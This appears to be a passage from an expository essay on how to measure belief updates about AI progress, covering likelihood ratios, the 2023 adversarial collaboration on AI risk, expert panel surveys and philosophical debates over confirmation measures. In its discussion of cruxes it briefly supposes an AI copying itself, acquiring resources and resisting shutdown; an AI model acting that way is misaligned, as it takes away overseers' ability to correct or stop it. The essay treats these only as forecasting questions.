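P(E given F) and P(E given not-F) are both weighted averages of P(E given C) and P(E given not-C), with different weights, so both lie between those two numbers. Their ratio therefore cannot be greater than the ratio of the larger number to the smaller, which is the likelihood ratio for the capability. If a demonstration has a likelihood ratio of 4 for the capability, its ratio for the forecast is at most 4. It reaches 4 only if the forecast is certain to come true with the capability and certain to fail without it.

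A second limit is that, however good the demonstration, the ratio for the forecast cannot exceed P(C given F) / P(C given not-F), the ratio the observer would get from learning for certain that the capability is real. For the engineer these probabilities are 68% and 19%, so the limit is 3.5. For the economist they are 39% and 29%, so the limit is 1.4. A company that wanted to move the economist's forecast would gain little from a more rigorous demonstration and would do better to offer evidence that mathematical ability speeds up AI research.

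In percentage points the rule is simpler:

rise in the forecast = rise in the capability × (forecast if the capability is real − forecast if it isn't)

Both observers saw the capability rise by 33 points. The engineer's forecast rose by 40% of that, or about 13 points, and the economist's by 5% of it, or less than 2 points.

Each further step weakens the evidence. Suppose the engineer thinks an AI catastrophe this century is 20% likely if AI systems do most AI research by 2030, and 5% likely if they don't. The demonstration then raises the engineer's probability of a catastrophe from 8.3% to 10.3%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, compared with 4 for the capability and 1.9 for the forecast about research.

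The limit does not hold if the demonstration affects the forecast in another way. For example, a capability that arrives ten years earlier than expected is also evidence about the pace of progress, and a demonstration can change how governments behave. Anyone who claims a larger update than the limit allows should be able to say how else the demonstration affects the forecast.

### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

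The largest attempt to find out why informed people disagree about long-range AI risk was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together on the evidence that would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023, and *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reported the results. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*.

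The institute recruited 22 people whose forecasts were far apart. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the institute's 2022 tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field well, and the institute expected each of them to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of the concerned participants.

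Everyone forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that would keep the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read essays on AI risk and questioned specialists. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and looked for *cruxes*, which are questions whose answers would change a person's forecast or narrow the gap between two people's forecasts. Participants and staff produced about 250 ideas for cruxes, and the institute turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts. It then developed four questions for forecasts that took about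 an hour.

| Probability of AI catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Median sceptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Median concerned participant | 25% | 20% |
| Mean sceptic | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Mean concerned participant | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The groups hardly converged. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them (one more corrected a typing error), so the sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell. In the concerned group, six participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them.

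Even the concerned group's small move had little to do with the sceptics. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and three of the six who lowered their forecasts said that governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than they had expected. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason. In this example of the other route, GPT-4 showed that AI was more capable, which might have raised these participants' fears, but it also provoked a response that lowered them.

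Readers of the 2022 tournament had suggested that its participants failed to converge because they had not understood one another's arguments. The follow-up study gives moderate evidence against this explanation. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked each side to list the other's best arguments, the lists closely matched the arguments the other side had given. For example, both groups wrote that extinction would require many things to go wrong and that killing everyone is hard. However, people may be able to summarise an argument without fully understanding it, and some participants still thought the other group had misunderstood them.

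The two groups agreed that AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100. The median sceptic gave this a 90% probability, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%. If a catastrophe could come only after such AI, the medians imply that the concerned group put the probability of catastrophe at about 23% once the AI existed, and the sceptics at about 0.13%. These figures are rough because the median answers to different questions may come from different people. But a demonstration that such AI was coming could hardly have settled the dispute over catastrophe, since both groups already expected it.

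The sceptics and the concerned group disagreed about what would happen next. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

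### Value of information and value of discrimination

Rosenberg and colleagues rated possible cruxes with two measures. The *value of information* of a question is how much a person expects their forecast to change on learning the answer. The *value of discrimination* is how much the answer is expected to change the gap between two people's forecasts. Both measures weight each possible answer by its probability, so a question scores poorly if the only answer that would greatly change someone's forecast is very unlikely.

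The report describes an illustrative sceptic who puts the probability of catastrophe at 1% and finds a crux with a 20% chance of coming true. The sceptic's probability rises to 3.37% if it does and falls to 0.41% if it doesn't. A positive answer raises the sceptic's odds from 0.0101 to 0.0349, a likelihood ratio of about 3.5. That is nearly as strong as the demonstration that took the engineer from 30% to 63% on the capability, but it raises the sceptic's probability by only 2.4 points. The sceptic would need three independent positive answers of this strength to go above 20%, and thinks there is about a 1% chance of getting three in a row.

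Most of the project's sceptics started much lower. Someone at 0.1% cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance to ever reaching 1%, because their current probability must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. So no crux they assessed honestly could have scored well in percentage points.

A question's score also depends on how one measures change. The report compares each question with an oracle that reveals whether AI will cause a catastrophe. On average, the illustrative sceptic expects the crux to move them by 0.95 percentage points and the oracle by 1.98, which makes the crux 48% as informative. The crux scores much lower on entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, which is zero for someone who is certain and greatest for someone at 50%. It removes about 9% of the sceptic's entropy, while the oracle would remove all of it. An illustrative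 concerned participant would fall from 25% to 6.2% if a crux with a 20% chance came true and rise to 29.7% otherwise. That crux removes about 5% of their entropy. These results fit the report's summary that at least half of each group had a question at least 5% to 10% as informative as the oracle.

Some questions that sound important have no value of information. In the Forecasting Research Institute's published data, one sceptic gave a 15% chance to a cyberattack that would kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030. The same sceptic gave a 3% chance to an AI catastrophe and would have kept it at 3% if the attack happened. The attack might have alarmed them, but they saw no connection between it and the catastrophe they were forecasting.

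The question whose answer was expected to reduce disagreement most was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would reduce the expected gap from 22.7 points to 21.48, or by about 5%.

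Learning the answer to a crux does not change the expected gap between two people if they agree on how likely the crux is and the concerned person's probability would stay above the sceptic's whatever the answer. By the averaging rule, each person's average posterior equals their prior, so the average distance between them stays the same. When the concerned person's probability would stay higher either way, a crux can narrow the gap in expectation only if the two people disagree about how likely it is.

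Suppose the illustrative sceptic meets someone at 25% who gives the same crux a 60% chance, and who would go to 30% if it came true and 17.5% if it didn't. The gap between them starts at 24 points. The sceptic expects the other person to come down to 20% on average, and the other person expects the sceptic to come up to 2.2%, so each expects the gap to narrow because the other will move. If the crux comes true, the gap widens to 26.6 points, because the concerned person rises further than the sceptic. If it doesn't, the gap shrinks to 17.1 points. For such a pair, most of the possible convergence in percentage points comes from years in which nothing alarming happens.

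Rosenberg and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in what the participants wanted to know. The sceptics' best cruxes were about lethal technologies and real cases of AI seeking power harmfully, while the concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were weak cruxes for both groups. A new record on a mathematics test would probably have changed few of these forecasts, even among participants who fully accepted the result.

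One of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. This could be simple conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would see a change of mind by someone they trusted as a sign of surprising new evidence.

No question resolving by 2030 explained much of the disagreement, for several possible reasons. The forecast concerns 2100, and seven years of news may reveal little about the following seventy. Better questions may also exist. Finally, people can interpret the same answer differently. If an AI is reported to have resisted being shut down, a concerned participant may imagine a system defying a government, while a sceptic may imagine a harmless event that technically meets the definition. The two would then give different probabilities of a catastrophe, even though they agree on every fact the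 question was meant to settle.

The strict definition of catastrophe accounts for only part of the disagreement. One reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general, and found the focus on extinction misleading. The groups were closer when asked whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, but the sceptics' median was still 1% and the concerned group's 32%. They came close to agreement only when the question covered a thousand years and several kinds of disaster, including a halving of the population and a severe loss of well-being. The sceptics then gave 30% and the concerned group 40%.

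The project's 22 participants were chosen for their disagreement, so their forecasts are weak evidence of how common such views are. The project also cannot show how people would respond to several surprises at once, because nobody made forecasts that depended on more than one crux. The expected 5% is therefore an estimate for one question, and the participants might converge much more by 2030 if several cruxes came true together.

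### How a panel moved in nine months

A later project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), tracks how people respond as results come in by regularly surveying AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and repeated a question from summer 2025 about AI's impact on society by 2040.

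Panellists answered on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their impact. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Each panellist assigned probabilities to the levels, and the institute calculated the average level each group expected.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
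|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, which halved the gap between the two groups. The gap between the experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% raised it by more than a level, and 11% lowered it by more than a level. The survey did not isolate the effect of any one demonstration, so the rise could reflect new results, wider use of AI, or discussion among the panellists.

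The same survey asked for forecasts of AI systems' *time horizon*, METR's measure of the length of the software tasks they can complete. Task length is defined by how long a human expert would need. When the survey opened, the best system could do tasks of about an hour and a half with 80% success. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's forecast and within half an hour of the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

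The experts' forecast implied that the time horizon would double about every seven months. Someone who kept that rate but started from the new result would have expected about 6.6 hours by the end of the year, nearly twice the original forecast of 3.4 hours. Forecasters had overreacted to a similar jump when OpenAI announced o3, so 6.6 hours might have been too high. But keeping the original forecast would have meant expecting almost no progress for the rest of 2026.

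The result should have changed some longer forecasts much more than others. Assuming that most of the survey's panel would agree at some point this century that artificial general intelligence existed, the median expert expected that agreement by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. The survey's definition required AI that could outperform a strong professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, whereas METR's measurement covers software tasks. A panellist who thought that software would be automated long before law or management could accept the whole result and barely change a forecast of 2050. A panellist who thought that better software engineering would speed up all AI research should have changed their forecast much more.

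### Agreement about now, disagreement about 2030

Anthropic's staff and the American public show the same pattern on a larger scale. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. But the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, as Park (2026) notes in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean account of the survey. In August 2026, Anthropic polled 1,334 staff and the polling company Morning Consult polled 10,980 adults.

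People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was very similar in strength among staff and US workers. The groups disagreed mainly about how fast AI would improve and how much it would help. Over half of the staff thought AI could handle at least four fifths of their current work by 2030, compared with 5% of US workers. When the researchers put each person's answers into an economic model, the median implied growth in US output in 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff. Beliefs about how much time AI saves accounted for the largest part of that difference.

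Staff build and use the most advanced models every day. Among those who used AI at work, 59% of staff said a task took a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26% of US adults. Sacher and colleagues think the groups have had different experiences of AI but do not seem to hold different theories of the labour market. That is plausible, but people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join an AI company, and staff have a financial interest in the company's success. The survey cannot separate these explanations, so the 91% is not simply what the public would believe if it knew more.

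The polls also differed in method, since members of the public could answer "don't know". The published percentages exclude the 12% to 21% who did so, depending on the question. Including them would lower the 39% to between 31% and 34%. Morning Consult repeated the survey in late September with 7,613 adults, and the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery rose to 44%. Park reports this as the largest change on any question, while the median growth forecast rose only from 5.4% to 5.6%.

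### When the evidence is an argument

All the cases so far involve people reacting to what AI systems did, or saying how they would react. An observer can also change a forecast in response to an argument about what a capability will lead to. In the example of the engineer and the economist, such an argument would affect the two conditional forecasts but not the estimate of whether the capability exists.

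Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, tested this at a public event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk on the case that advanced AI could cause human extinction, based on his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, followed by audience questions. The event tested the effect of arguments rather than demonstrations, so it provides no direct evidence of how people respond to a new AI capability.

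The 89 people who completed surveys before and after the event estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The change depended strongly on how much they had already heard about the subject.

| Earlier familiarity | People | Rose | Unchanged | Fell | Average change |
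|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

The groups had similar forecasts before the event, so the difference arose during it. A natural explanation is that the well-read had already taken the arguments into account, just as an observer who expects a demonstration updates little when it appears. The drop among experts is only two people out of ten, too few to show a trend.

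Kestin and Soares put the evidence for an upward shift at 3,734 to 1. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it, and the ratio compares the hypothesis that best fits these numbers with the hypothesis that each direction was equally likely. This ratio is too high because they chose the best-fitting hypothesis after seeing the data. Treating every possible share of upward moves as equally likely beforehand gives a ratio of about 590 to 1, which is still very strong evidence that people's answers rose. The shift is not evidence that the risk is high, since a persuasive talk would probably raise the answers whether or not its conclusion was true.

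The sample was also unusual. People chose to attend an event about AI and extinction, and their median estimate beforehand was in the 40% to 60% range. The median AI researcher in a 2023 survey gave 5% on a similar question that did not mention unimpeded companies. Although the polling was anonymous, attendees may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, Soares, who was also an author of the study.

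The Harvard audience and the sceptics of 2023 changed their views by similar amounts when measured in odds. The audience's average rose from odds of 1.02 to 1.32, a factor of 1.3, and the median sceptic's odds rose by a factor of 1.2. The audience seems far more open to persuasion when the changes are measured in percentage points, because the sceptics moved by only 0.02 points at the median after 80 hours of work. A sceptic at 0.10% who found the Harvard event as persuasive as the audience did would have ended at 0.13%.

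## Which measure suits which forecasting task

The Harvard audience and the median sceptic of 2023 moved by similar amounts in odds but very different amounts in percentage points. Both descriptions are accurate, so the choice between them depends on what one wants to know. A theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on confirmation helps with this choice by identifying one principle that distinguishes each of the measures D, R and L.

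### One principle for each measure

The theorem starts from two axioms that all four measures satisfy. *Formality* requires the degree of confirmation to depend only on the probabilities of the hypothesis, the evidence and the two together. *Final probability* requires that, when one observer compares two pieces of evidence for the same hypothesis, the one that would give it the higher posterior supports it more strongly.

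*New Axioms for Probability and Likelihood Ratio Measures* (Crupi, Chater and Tentori, 2013) points out that the final probability condition excludes a measure proposed by the philosopher Robert Nozick. His measure is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true minus its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose 90% of capable AI systems and 60% of incapable ones pass an easy test, while 20% of capable systems and 1% of incapable ones pass a hard test. Nozick's score is 0.30 for passing the easy test and 0.19 for passing the hard one. But an observer who starts out 30% confident that a system is capable should move to 39% after it passes the easy test and to 90% after it passes the hard one.

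If any one of three further principles is added to the two axioms, only one of the three measures satisfies them, along with any others that always rank cases in the same order as it does. The three principles are incompatible with one another.

The principle for D is *disjunction of alternatives*, which requires a demonstration to support a broader forecast more than a narrower one exactly when it raises the probability of the added possibilities. Suppose a demonstration takes someone from 10% to 20% on "AI will do most AI research before 2030", and from 30% to 40% on "AI will first do so between 2030 and 2045". Their probability for "by 2045" then goes from 40% to 60%. The added years became more probable, so the demonstration should support "by 2045" more than "before 2030". D is 20 points for "by 2045" and 10 for "before 2030", as the principle requires. R is lower for "by 2045" (1.5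 against 2) and L is 2.25 for both, so neither satisfies it.

R follows from the *law of likelihood*, the principle that evidence supports one hypothesis more than another exactly when it is more probable under the first. Suppose an AI system finds a serious flaw in a widely used program. An observer thinks this had a 50% chance of happening if the system understands code deeply, and a 40% chance if its training data included a description of the flaw. The discovery then supports deep understanding more than the training-data explanation, whatever prior the observer gave each.

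L follows from *modularity*. If two demonstrations are independent given whether the hypothesis is true, each must keep the same weight whether or not the other came before it. In the table, the sceptic from the earlier examples starts at 2% and watches three independent demonstrations, each with a likelihood ratio of 4.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 7.5% | 24.6% | 56.6% |
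| D | 5.5 points | 17.1 points | 32.0 points |
| R | 3.8 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| L | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Z | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |

Measured by D, the third demonstration counts for almost six times as much as the first, although they were equally good. This is only because the sceptic had moved towards the middle of the scale by then.

The computer scientist David Heckerman had already reached a similar result for L in *An Axiomatic Framework for Belief Updates* (1988). He took an update to be whatever turns a prior into a posterior, and proved that, given modularity, it must be some version of the likelihood ratio. His proof assumed that probabilities vary continuously, so it did not strictly cover even simple cases such as drawing balls from an urn. Crupi, Chater and Tentori's proofs for R and L do not need that assumption.

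Z extends two principles of deductive logic to partial support. If the evidence proves a hypothesis, then the falsity of the hypothesis proves the evidence false. If the evidence refutes a hypothesis, then the hypothesis refutes the evidence. Crupi and Tentori proved that Z is the only measure, up to ordinal equivalence, that extends both.

The undecided observer, for example, gives the hypothesis a 30% chance. They think the demonstration has a 40% chance of appearing if the hypothesis is true and a 10% chance if it is false. Seeing the demonstration raises their probability for the hypothesis to 63%, which removes 47% of their doubt. Learning instead that the hypothesis was false would raise their probability that the demonstration would not appear from 81% to 90%, which also removes 47% of their doubt. D is 33 points for the first change and 9 points for the second.

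### Reporting one demonstration, and adding up several

Someone who reports a demonstration to the public does not know each reader's prior, so the only measure they can pass on is L, the likelihood ratio, which each reader can multiply by their own prior odds. If the believer at 85% added the undecided observer's gain of 33 points, they would end at 118%, and if they multiplied their prior by the undecided observer's R of 2.1, they would end at 179%. If the sceptic at 2% applied the undecided observer's Z and removed 47% of their doubt, they would rise to 48%, although a likelihood ratio of 4 warrants only 7.5%.

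This is why L is common when one person runs a test and another acts on the result. A laboratory, for example, can say how well a blood sample matches without having an opinion about whether the defendant is guilty. Good reported that Alan Turing used the likelihood ratio for codebreaking in the Second World War and called it the factor in favour of a hypothesis. According to Crupi, Chater and Tentori, doctors now use it to summarise the value of a diagnostic test, and forensic scientists use it to describe the weight of a piece of evidence.

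L is also the best measure for adding up several demonstrations, because the value its logarithm gives each one doesn't depend on the observer's current probability. D, the logarithm of R and the logarithm of L are all what philosophers call *strictly additive*, meaning that the support from two pieces of evidence equals the support from one plus the support from the other once the observer has taken the first into account. The sceptic's gains on D, for example, add up to 54.6 points, the full move from 2% to 56.6%. But the sceptic had to know their probability after the first demonstration to calculate the 17.1 points for the second. On the logarithm of L, each demonstration is worth 2 bits, and the three are worth 6 bits to any observer who accepts the ratios.

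Z can be combined across demonstrations only while all the evidence points the same way, because its formula changes when the evidence turns unfavourable. The three demonstrations left the sceptic with 94%, 82% and 58% of their previous doubt, respectively. Multiplying these gives 44%, and 44% of the original 98% doubt is the 43% that remains.

### When the alternative covers several dates

L has one serious limit. A likelihood ratio compares a hypothesis with its denial, which in forecasting is usually a *composite hypothesis*, one that covers several more specific possibilities. For example, "not before 2030" covers 2031, 2060 and never. The probability of a demonstration, given that AI does not take over most AI research before 2030, therefore depends on which of these possibilities the observer considers likely.

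Suppose two observers are forecasting when AI will do most AI research. Observer A expects it late and observer B expects it early. They agree on how probable a new demonstration was if A is right and how probable it was if B is right.

| | Before 2030 | 2030–2045 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the demonstration | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| A's prior | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| A's posterior | 20% | 40% | 40% |
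| B's prior | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| B's posterior | 65% | 26% | 9% |

Each observer multiplies their prior for each date by the likelihood, then rescales the three results to sum to 100%. A gets 0.06, 0.12 and 0.12, which sum to 0.30. Dividing each by 0.30 gives posteriors of 20%, 40% and 40%.

Two observers who agree about everything the demonstration shows can still have different likelihood ratios L for "before 2030", entirely because their priors differ. The numerator is 0.6 for both. The denominator is the probability of the demonstration if "before 2030" is false, which is an average of 0.4 for "2030–2045" and 0.2 for "later", weighted by the observer's relative priors for the two periods. A thinks "later" is twice as probable as "2030–2045", so A's weights are one third and two thirds, which give a denominator of 0.27 and a ratio of 2.25. B's weights are three fifths and two fifths,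 which give 0.32 and a ratio of 1.9.

Both observers started at 30% for "2030–2045" and thought the demonstration had a 0.4 chance of appearing in that case, but A rose to 40% and B fell to 26%. Across all the periods, A had expected to see the demonstration with a probability of only 0.30, which is below 0.4, so seeing it raised A's probability for 2030–2045. B had expected it with a probability of 0.46, so seeing it lowered B's. The demonstration was therefore evidence for 2030–2045 given A's beliefs and evidence against it given B's.

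*A Logic for Reasoning about Evidence* describes the same limit in general terms. The log-likelihood ratio can only compare a hypothesis with its negation, so the paper gives each hypothesis its own likelihood. A forecaster who wants to inform people with different timelines should likewise publish 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 instead of a single ratio for "before 2030". A reader who starts at 20%, 20% and 60% can then calculate updated probabilities of 37.5%, 25% and 37.5%.

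Only the proportions between the likelihoods matter, so a demonstration with likelihoods of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 would give each reader the same posteriors as one with 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. This is an instance of the *likelihood principle*, which *Qualitative Robust Bayesianism* describes as the condition under which all Bayesians, whatever their priors, agree that two pieces of evidence are equivalent. The forecaster can therefore update without knowing exactly how probable the demonstration was. It is enough to judge that it was three times as probable if AI will do most AI research before 2030 as if that will happen after 2045, and twice as probable if it will happen in between.

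A reader who still wants one number for "before 2030" can either settle for a range or judge each composite hypothesis by its best-fitting member, as *A measure of evidence based on the likelihood-ratio statistics* (2015) does. The range follows from the three likelihoods. The average likelihood for the later dates must lie between 0.2 and 0.4, so anyone who accepts the three likelihoods must have a ratio between 1.5 and 3. Under the second method, the best-fitting part of "not before 2030" is "2030–2045", so the ratio is 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5, whatever the observer's prior. However, this result does not follow the ordinary rules of probability, and it is the most cautious figure in the range. An observer who thinks 2030–2045 is nearly impossible should update by a factor closer to 3.

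L also leaves out part of the movement, because it concerns one date at a time. To measure how far a whole set of beliefs has shifted, statisticians use the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. For each possibility, take the base-2 logarithm of the posterior divided by the prior, which is the logarithm of R. Then average these, weighting each by its posterior:

KL divergence = sum of posterior × log₂(posterior / prior)

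For A, the divergence is 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.415 − 0.4 × 0.585, or 0.13 bits. For B, it is 0.09 bits. The demonstration therefore changed A's overall beliefs more than B's, which fits with A having found it more surprising. The divergence is zero only if no probability has changed.

KL divergence measures the shift in an observer's beliefs in bits, which are different from the bits of evidence that L measures. The demonstration worth 2 bits of evidence to each of the sceptic, the undecided observer and the believer shifted their beliefs by 0.07, 0.34 and 0.09 bits respectively. D ranks the three shifts in the same order. KL divergence doesn't show the direction of a shift, so a person who moved towards later dates could have the same figure as one who moved towards earlier dates. It also ignores how far apart the dates are, although moving 10% of one's belief from "before 2030" to "later" is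 a bigger change of outlook than moving 10% from "2030–2045" to "later".

### Decisions, bets and remaining doubt

The encyclopedia article *Statistics, Foundations of* separates three questions about a positive medical test: whether it is evidence of the disease, how strongly to believe that the patient has the disease, and whether to treat. The likelihood ratio is enough to answer only the first question. Making a decision also requires a probability and a view of what is at stake.

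D is the natural measure when the stakes scale with probability. Suppose an insurer must set aside money for a policy that pays $10 million if current AI systems can do original mathematics at a professional level. Each percentage point of probability adds $100,000 to the reserve. After the demonstration with a ratio of 4, an insurer with the sceptic's prior would add about $0.55 million, one with the undecided observer's prior $3.3 million, and one with the believer's prior $1.1 million. L is 4 in all three cases, so it doesn't reflect these differences.

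An example by the philosopher George Schlesinger is often used against D, but it also shows that D is useful for measuring how much news adds to a risk. Engineers thought a type of aircraft had a one in a billion chance of crashing on any flight, until an inspection revealed a flaw that raised the chance to 1 in 100. Soldiers landing in gliders behind enemy lines faced a 26% chance of dying, and bad weather raised it to 27%. D is about one percentage point in each case. Schlesinger thought the inspection confirmed a crash far more strongly than the weather confirmed a death, and L fits his judgment, with a ratio of about 10 million for the inspection and 1.05 for the weather. But if a crash kills everyone on board, each traveller's risk of death rose by about the same amount. A passenger and a soldier who value their lives equally, and who consider only the added risk, should be equally worried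 by the news.

Other decisions depend only on whether the posterior reaches a threshold, so neither D nor L is enough. Suppose a company will restrict an AI model once it thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has some dangerous ability. A demonstration with a likelihood ratio of 4 could raise the company's estimate from 2% to 7.5%, which changes nothing, or from 3% to 11%, which triggers the restriction. A prior of 30% would have triggered it already.

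Comparing two forecasters on a single result is simpler, because it requires only the probability each gave to what happened. In the Olympiad bet, Yudkowsky gave the medal a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%, so the result doubled the odds on Yudkowsky's picture of AI relative to Christiano's. The calculation doesn't require an estimate of how probable the medal was if both men were wrong.

A weakness of such comparisons is that a forecaster can win a bet with a result that counts against their own theory. Suppose an onlooker thought three pictures of AI equally probable before the contest: Yudkowsky's, Christiano's and one in which AI was advancing so fast that a medal had a 50% chance. After the medal, the onlooker should give Yudkowsky's picture 22%, Christiano's 11% and the fast picture 68%. Yudkowsky's picture is now twice as probable as Christiano's, but it has fallen from 33%.

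Z suits people who are already confident and want to know how much of their remaining doubt a demonstration removes. Suppose an auditor is 99% sure that an AI system will not leak customers' data, and a new test raises this to 99.9%. Z is 0.9, because the test removed 90% of the remaining doubt. If the auditor approves a thousand such systems, the expected number of bad ones falls from ten to one. D is less than one percentage point and R is 1.01, so by either of those measures the test hardly seems worth running. The doubt that remains is the old doubt multiplied by 1 − Z, so a Z of 0.9 would leave someone who started at 50% with a doubt of 5%, which might be far too much for a system that handles medical records.

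### Choosing which test to run

D, R, L and Z all describe a result that someone already has, so they can mislead people who are deciding which test to run. In the handbook chapter *Confirmation*, Hájek and Joyce (2008) imagine a town of 990 Baptists, 2 Catholics and 8 Buddhists. The hypothesis is that Ellen, a randomly chosen resident, is not a Buddhist. Learning that she is a Baptist or that she is a Catholic would prove it, so each of the four measures gives the two facts the same score. But asking whether she is a Baptist is much more useful, because a "no" would cut the probability of the hypothesis from 99.2% to 20%, whereas a "no" to the Catholic question would leave it almost unchanged.

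Hájek and Joyce call the difference between the two possible posteriors the *probative* value of the evidence. It is the gap in the averaging rule. A large gap is not enough to make a test worth running, though, because one of the outcomes may be very improbable. The average number of points by which an observer will move is

average movement = 2 × P(E) × P(not-E) × gap

The undecided observer, whose prior is 30%, can choose between two tests. On the moderate test, a capable system has a 40% chance of success and an incapable one 10%, so a success has a likelihood ratio of 4. On the very hard test, the chances are 5% and 0.1%, so a success has a likelihood ratio of 50.

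| | Moderate test | Very hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 19% | 1.6% |
| Posterior after success | 63% | 96% |
| Posterior after failure | 22% | 29% |
| Gap | 41 points | 67 points |
| Average movement | 12.6 points | 2.1 points |
| Average KL divergence | 0.08 bits | 0.02 bits |

The very hard test could provide stronger evidence and has a wider gap, but the observer should expect to learn much less from it. D would be useless for this choice without the absolute value, because rises and falls always average to zero. The average movement is the same quantity as the value of information that Rosenberg and colleagues calculated for their cruxes.

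The moderate test is still the wrong choice for some observers. If an observer would change course only at a probability of at least 90%, the moderate test can never lead to that change, while the very hard test has a 1.6% chance of doing so. For a decision, the right measure is how much the test would improve the decision on average, across its possible results.

### Monists and pluralists

Philosophers who argue that only one measure is correct are *monists*. Crupi, Chater and Tentori count Good, Heckerman and Fitelson as monists who favor L, and Milne as one who favors R. *Pluralists* hold that several measures are legitimate.

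R has the fewest defenders left. The encyclopedia's entry reports some consensus that the objections to it are compelling. One objection is that R depends on how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true and how probable it is overall, but not directly on how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes' Theorem* gives the example of students who may have taken algebra or geometry. On R, learning that a student passed supports "took geometry" slightly more than "took algebra". But students have a 44% chance of passing without geometry and only a 0.7% chance without algebra, so passing multiplies the odds of "took geometry" by 2.16 and the odds of "took algebra" by 106.2. R works best in comparisons like the Olympiad bet, where the possibility that both hypotheses are false doesn't matter, but the two likelihoods are enough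 for those comparisons without R.

L has the most systematic defence. The philosopher José Zalabardo set three conditions for a measure and argued that L meets them all. The measure must match Schlesinger's judgement about the aircraft and the gliders, which rules out D. It must satisfy final probability, which rules out Nozick's measure. And if two hypotheses make their respective evidence equally probable, it must assign more support to the one whose falsity would make its evidence less probable, which rules out R.

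L gives odd results as a measure of how much more probable a hypothesis has become. David Glass and Mark McCartney, who also favour L, describe evidence that raises one hypothesis from 67% to 99% and evidence that raises another from 10% to 76%. L is 38 for the first and 28.5 for the second, although the second increase is larger. Roche, in *Confirmation, increase in probability, and the likelihood ratio measure*, distinguishes four ways to make "increase in probability" precise and argues that L is inadequate on each of them. Roche is a pluralist, so this isn't an argument for abandoning L, but it does mean that a likelihood ratio should not be used to report how much a demonstration raised people's probabilities.

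Franz Huber defends D, and it gives the insurer the right answer. But it cannot be the only measure, because a reader with a different prior can't work out from a change in percentage points alone how much to update.

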